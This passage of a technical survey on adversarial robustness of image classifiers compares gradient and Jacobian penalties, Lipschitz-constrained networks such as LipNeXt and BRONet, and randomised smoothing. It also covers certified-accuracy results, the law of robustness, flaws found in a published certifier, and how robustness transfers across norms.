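Penalising the slopes of the class scores avoids the confidence loophole, in which a network shrinks its loss gradient just by scaling up its scores. The slopes of all C scores form the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per class and one column per colour value. Its squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖²_F, is the sum of its squared entries.

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replace these passes with a single random one. They draw a random unit vector v with one entry per class and compute the gradient of the weighted score v₁z₁ + … + v_C z_C, which equals vJ. Each squared entry of v averages 1/C and the products of different entries average zero, so

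‖J‖²_F = C · E[ ‖vJ‖² ]

Random noise on the pixels can estimate the same quantity, but here only the few class scores are randomly weighted, and the derivatives with respect to all the pixels are exact. Hoffman and colleagues prove that for ten classes the standard deviation of one estimate is at most about 120% of the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images should reduce this to about 12%. In their tests, one projection per image gave almost the same network as the exact calculation and took 1.3 to 2 times the computation of ordinary training. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) had used the same projection in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* and found it somewhat better to penalise the scores than the probabilities.

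The penalty reduced the Frobenius norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 without reducing accuracy. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the norm fell from 115 to 4.0 and accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Weight decay reduced the norm only to 29.4, and dropout raised it to 184.

Hoffman and colleagues report that their penalty beats adversarial training on MNIST, but the baseline was weak. It was trained on one-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel and tested with PGD perturbations of up to 32/255, about twelve times as large. Their evaluation used PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks but not AutoAttack, which did not yet exist. On CIFAR-10, they suspected that PGD overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

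Hoffman and colleagues' method comes unusually close to no-knowledge robustness. It uses no perturbation budget, and they chose its regularisation strength on MNIST by clean accuracy and accuracy under random noise, then reused that value on CIFAR-10. Only the choice of the Euclidean norm reflects a particular type of attack.

### An ImageNet transformer trained without perturbed images

Researchers long regarded gradient penalties as much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged this view with a Swin transformer, an image network that divides a picture into patches. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and continued for 100 epochs with the objective

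0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. Because 1.2 is one and a half times 0.8, this objective is proportional to the first-order estimate of the worst loss at 6/255. The designers thus supplied both the norm and an approximate budget, and left out only the search.

The table compares the result with a leading adversarial training recipe on the same type of network. The columns for 1/255 to 4/255 give accuracy under AutoAttack.

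| Training | Clean (%) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At the standard ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute per batch. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. The usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains, and the penalty lowers clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training does.

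One-step adversarial training would take even less compute, with four passes through the network per batch instead of five, but it collapsed in this setting. After 57 epochs, a network trained that way had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack but less than 10% against 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, it was slightly less robust than the penalised network.

The evaluation gives little reason to suspect gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based components changed accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks changed it by 0.08. Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while 100-step PGD on the penalised network itself left 54%. Direct attacks should be stronger in this way when gradients are informative. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. Because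 the penalty is on the slope of the loss, training could in principle have exploited the confidence loophole. The AutoAttack result shows that this did not happen to any great extent, perhaps because the training recipe blends images and softens labels, which discourages extreme confidence. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues relied on AutoAttack rather than an attack designed for their method.

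Their CIFAR-10 result is less impressive. The table sets it beside earlier results for networks of similar size under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard, random corners | 69.95 | 36.90 |
| Gradient penalty (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | 77.74 | 39.60 |
| Adversarial training (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | 69.81 | 42.05 |
| One-step adversarial training (Wong, Rice and Kolter) | 83.34 | 43.21 |
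| PGD adversarial training (PRBench) | 83.83 | 46.34 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues emphasise that the penalty gives 8 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training. However, their adversarial baseline is poor on clean images, and the other two adversarially trained networks beat the penalised one on both measures, although this comparison is rough because the training recipes differ. The penalised network improves on Jin and Rinard's on both measures, which suggests that using the exact gradient works better than using a pair of random corners.

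### Why the activation function matters

The same penalty failed completely on one common type of network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with one of two smooth alternatives, GeLU or SiLU, briefly retrained the network to recover its accuracy, and then applied each defence. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean (%) | Penalty, AutoAttack (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, AutoAttack (%) |
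|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU adds 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty and only 1 point with adversarial training.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows a likely reason. At the image (0.50, 0.50), unit 1 is on with a pre-activation of 0.05, and the score has slopes of −2 and 4, so the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is 6. If unit 1 were off, the slopes would both be 1 and the norm would be 2. Training could turn unit 1 off by lowering its constant term. But the slopes stay the same as the pre-activation falls from 0.05 towards zero, and only then jump. A penalty on the slopes therefore has zero derivative with respect to the constant term, and does not contribute to its gradient descent update. A GeLU unit replaces the sharp corner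 with a curve. Its slope falls steadily from 0.54 at a pre-activation of 0.05 to 0.30 at −0.25, so each small reduction in the constant term reduces the penalty.

In a ReLU network, the penalty can in effect only shrink weights, which also weakens the features the network needs. That would fit the result, because the ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy too. The optimisation itself broke down, whereas a network that had only hidden its gradients would have kept high clean accuracy and failed under attack.

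Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU and still gained real robustness. Their finite difference compares the loss at two points, so it can capture the effect of a unit that switches between them, though their step was short. They also trained at different penalty strengths and on other architectures. Any of these differences might explain the result, but no experiment has separated them. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, and they suggest this may be another reason earlier attempts failed.

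### Larger budgets, other norms and points between the images

The gap between the penalised Swin transformer and the adversarially trained one grows from 0.4 points at ε = 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Curvature would produce this pattern, because the first-order part of the loss increase grows in proportion to ε and the part due to curvature grows roughly with ε². The adversarially trained network also had the advantage of being trained at exactly 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stays below 10 points up to 32/255.

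An appendix to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* shows where the difference arises. At the clean images, the two robust networks have almost the same gradients and curvature. Both have an average gradient length of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network, and the largest curvature of the loss averages 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the other robust one. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each image towards an adversarial example, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. The penalty had flattened the loss at clean images, where it was computed during training, but less so a short distance away.

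Adding Gaussian noise to the images before measuring the gradient raised robust accuracy slightly, from 51.66% to 52.04%. Measuring the gradient at adversarial examples raised it to 56.49%, just above adversarial training alone, but meant searching for adversarial examples again.

All of their tests bound the perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. One check used the ℓ2 gradient direction for each step of PGD but kept the ℓ∞ limit. Accuracy was 65%, so this was a weaker attack on the same threat model. The ImageNet result therefore provides no evidence about robustness to an unseen norm or another kind of change. Since the penalty is the first-order version of ℓ∞ adversarial training, there is no strong reason to expect it to carry over to unseen attacks better than adversarial training does.

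A second method in the same paper assumes much less about the attack. It trains the network so that the gradient of a class score lines up with the edges in the image, and it ignores the gradient's size. For each image, the method computes how strongly brightness changes at every pixel, picks a class according to the network's own probabilities, and rewards similarity between the gradient of that class's score and the resulting edge map. A Swin transformer trained this way had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

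This is a striking result for a penalty with no norm, budget or perturbation. JARN, which also made gradients resemble images, had almost no robustness under AutoAttack. But the edge method is fragile, since two close variants produced no robustness. In one of them, the gradient matched the edges in size but flipped sign from pixel to pixel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept the version that withstood attacks, so attacks did influence the design.

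### How well local estimates predict attacks

If the local Lipschitz constant determines robustness, measuring it should show which networks and images are vulnerable. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers either estimate it by sampling or prove an upper bound.

The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues (2018), which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* reviews, uses sampling. It measures gradient norms at random points around an image and estimates the largest by fitting an extreme value distribution to them. Dividing the score margin by this estimate gives a radius within which the image should be safe from attack. Sampling can miss the steepest point, which makes the radius too large.

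Finlay and Oberman used the same technique to estimate ω and then checked their safety condition against attacks. For the weakly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimate implied an error of at most 19.4% at 2/255, but the attacks produced 24.9%. For the strongly penalised network at 8/255, the estimated limit was 55.3% and the attacks produced 58.7%. Finlay and Oberman therefore call these bounds heuristic. The estimates were better at ranking networks. For ℓ2 attacks, they ranked five CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as the measured distances, except that the top two were swapped.

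*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) proves upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant within a ball around an input, working through the network one layer at a time. For one randomly generated network of 30 layers, multiplying the layers' separate bounds gives a constant of about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the chosen input is 0.0015. The paper's bound approaches the gradient norm only when the ball is very small. A gradient penalty thus controls the Lipschitz constant in a tiny neighbourhood of the input, and the constant over the rest of the attack budget depends on curvature.

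Xu and Sivaranjani also compared two small MNIST networks, one trained with Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty. At each of eight ℓ2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2, the penalised network had both a lower average bound and a lower failure rate under PGD. This agreement between the bound and the failure rate is encouraging, but it involves only two networks, and they computed the bounds at only 20 points.

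Within a network, the simple gradient norm also helps distinguish images that withstand an attack from those that do not. In the adversarially trained Swin transformer, it averaged 11.0 for images still classified correctly under ten-step PGD and 75.9 for the rest. Part of this difference may come from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, since their loss gradients are usually large. The norm can fail as a way to compare the robustness of different networks, as the two robust transformers with nearly equal gradients show.

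Estimates from random neighbours are the least reliable. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* adds Gaussian noise to each training image and penalises the network when its internal representation moves more than 0.032 times as far as the input. At the end of training, 25% of sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded this limit. The average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, so the true constant must be at least that large and is probably much larger. A linear map from 3,072 inputs to the 64 outputs used there would stretch distances at least seven times as much in its steepest direction as in a typical random one.

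On MNIST, the penalty roughly doubled the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network, from 0.91 to 1.79 with an ordinary final layer. On CIFAR-10 with a classifier based on prototypes, the penalty left the average unchanged at 0.194. With an ordinary final layer, the penalty reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.0 points on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The paper also warns of an error in its early experiments, where the attack maximised the training loss with the Lipschitz penalty included. This weakened the attack and made the network look far more robust than it was.

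It is not clear whether anyone has repeated the ImageNet result of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, and more recent work has mostly used much smaller networks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) estimates the network's most sensitive directions without differentiating with respect to the input. On images with 784 pixels, it finds seven such directions. Removing them from an adversarial perturbation eliminates about two thirds of its effect, while removing seven random directions eliminates almost none. Training takes slightly less compute than three-step adversarial training. The method is meant for small ℓ2 perturbations, and multi-step adversarial training does substantially better against large ones.

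## Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound and smoothing by noise

A gradient penalty lowers the slope at the training images, but the network can still be steep elsewhere. Other methods give a bound that holds for every input. Some build the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, while randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Both approaches give each prediction a certificate, a proved radius within which no perturbation changes it.

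### From a margin to a safe radius

Suppose the vector of class scores has a known Lipschitz constant L for the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ then moves this vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. To change the prediction, an attacker must close the gap between the top score and a rival, and the most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other equally. If each score moves by a, the gap shrinks by 2a while the score vector moves by √2·a. The gap therefore never shrinks by more than √2·L‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change as long as

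‖δ‖₂ < (top score − runner-up) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1, a top score of 0.90 and a runner-up of 0.56, the radius is 0.34/√2, or about 0.24. Computing it takes one pass through the network.

Brau and colleagues compare a 1-Lipschitz classifier with an ordinary ResNet-56 on a CIFAR-10 image. The 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24. The ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 removes all of it, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that length would change each colour value by a third of a step on the 0–255 scale.

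A stable prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and whose predictions are certified at a stated radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

The share of predictions certified as stable can be close to the share that attacks fail to change. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified 95.74% of a small MNIST network's predictions at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Their attacks failed to change 97.46% of the network's predictions, so the true share of stable predictions lies between these two figures. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the formula assumes that the margin shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary.

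### Bounding each layer

The product of the Lipschitz constants of successive layers is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A ReLU has constant 1. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the constant of the whole network. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, the product is 4 even though the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each has constant 1, and so does any product of them. Most designs therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices.

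Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, do this with a penalty on each weight matrix W:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.80 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. Repeating this to convergence after every weight update would take too much computation, so training takes only a few steps per update and the weights end up close to orthogonal. The small errors that remain multiply across layers, so thirty layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 1.05 could together stretch a perturbation by a factor of 4.3.

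Parameterisation removes this error by computing the weights from free parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and W is a rotation whose angle is that number. Gradient descent can change the angle without breaking the constraint, but training has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it at every step. Convolutions make this harder. BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) handles them in the frequency domain, where arithmetic with complex numbers keeps it from taking full advantage of fast low-precision hardware.

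The optimiser can also enforce the constraint. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal matrices and make every update a small rotation:

W ← W · exp(A)

The matrix A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. Updates are small in large networks, so I + A + A²/2 usually approximates exp(A) well enough. Because the errors accumulate, Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

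LipNeXt must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. The design avoids attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

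### Training for a larger margin

A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot scale up its scores without limit, which removes the confidence loophole of gradient penalties. But it can still classify images correctly by margins so small that the certified radii are useless. To certify an image at the common radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.20. An image with scores of 0.50 and 0.35 has a margin of 0.15, which gives a certified radius of only 0.11.

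Training therefore has to reward larger margins. One method subtracts 0.20 from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss, so a narrow lead still produces a substantial loss. GloRo (Leino and colleagues, 2021) adds an extra class meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus 0.20. In the example this score is 0.55, which is higher than the correct class's 0.50, so training treats the image as an error.

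These losses contain both a norm and a radius, so the designer still has to anticipate how large the attacker's perturbations will be. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, each with 2 billion parameters. Clean accuracy was 57.0% for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the larger.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no special layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible ℓ2 radius for Gaussian noise when nothing is known about the network except how often it gives each answer. In a slightly simplified form, the procedure is:

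1. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Classify the noisy copy, and repeat this thousands of times with fresh noise.
3. Return the most common class.
4. Use the vote counts to compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability of that class.
5. If p is above one half, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p is 0.90 and 0.58 when p is 0.99.

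An attack of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Cohen and colleagues show that, among networks that give the winning class the same share p of the vote before the attack, this share falls fastest if the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Only the noise along the shift then matters, and its standard deviation is σ, so the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Because this is the worst case, the result applies to any architecture.

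Noise training alone left the networks in PRBench with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it becomes useful when the prediction is the class the network chooses most often across many noisy copies of the image. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by finding one misclassified point near the image, but changing this vote requires making another class win across the noisy copies. Noise training makes that harder because it directly improves accuracy on such copies.

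Smoothing also uses much larger noise than PRBench. On CIFAR-10, noise with a σ of 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 steps on the 255-step colour scale and a total length of about 14. By the square-root rule, it reaches flat boundaries about 0.25 away, which is similar to the certified radii. PRBench's uniform noise of up to 0.03 reaches flat boundaries only about 0.02 away.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier smoothing methods in which noise training greatly raises certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the input), certified accuracy is 10.2–12.8% without noise training, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 55.7–69.8% with it.

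Stability training serves the same purpose. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) combined it with noise at test time, and stressed that they did not claim stability training alone gives robustness. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied it to 500,000 additional CIFAR-10-like images labelled by another network, which raised certified ℓ2 accuracy by about 5 points.

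Smoothing is itself a way of imposing a Lipschitz bound. Let q(x) be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of x to a given class. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(q(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original network is. Brau and colleagues use this to recover the general form of Cohen and colleagues' certificate. The difference between two such scores has a constant of at most 2/σ, so the safe radius is

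(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes.

When the noise is symmetric, the vote does not change any of a two-class linear classifier's answers, and the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. Any robustness the vote adds must therefore come from averaging over a curved or irregular boundary.

More noise makes the score flatter but obscures the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.50 and 44% with σ = 1.00.

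Certification takes a lot of computation and has a small chance of error. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.1%. With those settings, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80 when σ = 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 0.95. Hu and colleagues note that the computation required has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 test images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a local linear approximation of the network.

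### Which attacks a certificate covers

The guarantee covers every perturbation within the certified radius, whatever attack method produces it, known or not. A stronger attack therefore cannot lower certified accuracy the way AutoAttack reduced JARN's robust accuracy to 0.3%.

Certified accuracy falls gradually as the perturbation budget grows, because each image has its own certified radius. For the largest LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, it falls from 81.7% at a budget of 36/255 to 55.8% at 108/255.

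A change of norm can make the guarantee almost worthless. On an input with d values,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the common certified radius of 36/255. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.65/255, which is less than one colour step.

In an ordinary image file, where values change in whole steps, the certificate covers a one-step change to any 1,296 of the 3,072 values, but not to all of them. It also covers a 36-step change to a single value.

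Converting guarantees between norms can still be useful for small budgets. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* cites work that obtained state-of-the-art ℓ∞ guarantees by converting the ℓ2 guarantees of Gaussian smoothing. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, which smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.50 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies only 1.60, so the defender would need more noise or many more copies. The exact verification that Jin and Rinard used avoids the conversion, but they applied it only to a small network, which had a certified accuracy of 21.04%.

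Changes such as rotation or rewording fall largely outside these certificates.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with BRONet on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean (%) | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
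| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Generated images improve certified accuracy more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt does. At 36/255, they add 7.7 points to BRONet's certified accuracy, whereas a LipNeXt of similar size is only 0.6 points ahead of BRONet when neither uses them. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

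With enough data and parameters, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has become small. The largest LipNeXt network reaches 92.7%, against about 95% for ordinary networks. On ImageNet the loss is still severe:

| Method | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
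| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | – | 1 | 57 | 37 |

The ordinary Swin transformer in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments had 84.19% clean accuracy, 27 points more than the best result here. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than BRONet's, although LipNeXt has over twenty times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt used no generated images.

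At a radius of 1, smoothing from 2019 does much better than the 2026 Lipschitz network on both measures. The Lipschitz network's guarantee is deterministic and takes one pass per image, which may matter more to some users than 15 points of certified accuracy. But a radius of 1 is small on ImageNet. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.

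### The law of robustness

Smooth networks may need to be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d input values. Suppose the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than this noise should allow, so that it must have memorised part of it. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

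√(nd / p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. If the law applied directly, a model with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of order 55 or more. A model would need about 150 million parameters to have a constant of order 1.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any smooth function nearly constant over most inputs. A given function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

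Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but they call this estimate highly speculative. It depends on a guess at the effective dimension of photographs, which is much smaller than their number of pixels. LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters, which is below that range.

The law depends heavily on its assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that order n parameters, rather than nd, may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant that holds for any bounded distribution. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound imposes almost no restriction. The original law also doesn't apply if training stops before the model memorises the noise.

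Hu and colleagues' experiments support part of the argument for larger networks. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the number of parameters lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The law is about fitting the training data smoothly, while certified accuracy also depends on how well the network generalises to new images.

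### Errors in the certifier

A proof about a network is useful only if the program that computes the certificate is correct. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws in the published GloRo code.

The most striking flaw affected networks with small weights in some layers. The code estimated each layer's Lipschitz constant with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and rescales it. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before rescaling. When the weights were small enough, this addition shrank the vector at every step and made the estimated constant far too low.

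Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This barely changed the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness.

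A second flaw made the code certify predictions at any radius when all class scores were equal. An attacker with access to the network could search for an input that produced such a tie. The third flaw was a rounding error that made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for extremely small weights and certify everything.

Even a correct implementation of the power method is unsafe for certification, because it approaches the true constant from below. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues therefore use Gram iteration, which approaches from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and then undoes the repeated squaring with further square roots. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the two methods give:

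| Iterations | Power method, starting halfway between the axes | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. For an MNIST network trained with the GloRo method, the certifier gave a certified accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3. This was only 0.01 percentage points below the old code's figure, so the flaws made little difference for a network that nobody had manipulated.

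The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 19 hours for a network with 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. The program's proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern that, because LipNeXt is trained at low precision, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

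In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) build a network from blocks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and state that any stack of these blocks has the same bound. But the constants multiply, so the bound for ten blocks is 1,024, and a certified radius computed with the constant 2 could be up to 512 times too large.

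## How far robustness carries over to other kinds of attack

A certificate in one norm guarantees little in another, but networks often withstand attacks that no proof covers. Researchers test this by training a network for one threat model and attacking it with others. They have mostly tested adversarially trained networks, so there is less evidence on attack-free methods.

### From one norm to another

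Maini and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 networks against PGD attacks in a single norm, then attacked it in three norms. Their ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move every colour value by about one step out of 255, or change twelve values from 0 to 1. The last column counts only the images that a network still classifies correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
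|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst example (MAX) | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, every example (AVG) | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, combined search (MSD) | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Robustness carries over best from ℓ2 training, which also preserves the most clean accuracy, but under ℓ∞ attacks the ℓ2-trained network has little more than half the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained one. The ℓ1-trained network holds up reasonably well against the ℓ1 version of PGD used in training, but gradient-free attacks break it even in the ℓ1 norm.

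The differences are larger on MNIST. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 keeps 90.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks of size 10. Maini and colleagues found that many of its first-layer filters act as thresholds. Since most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, a threshold can remove a change of 0.3 to every pixel, but not a change that completely flips a few pixels.

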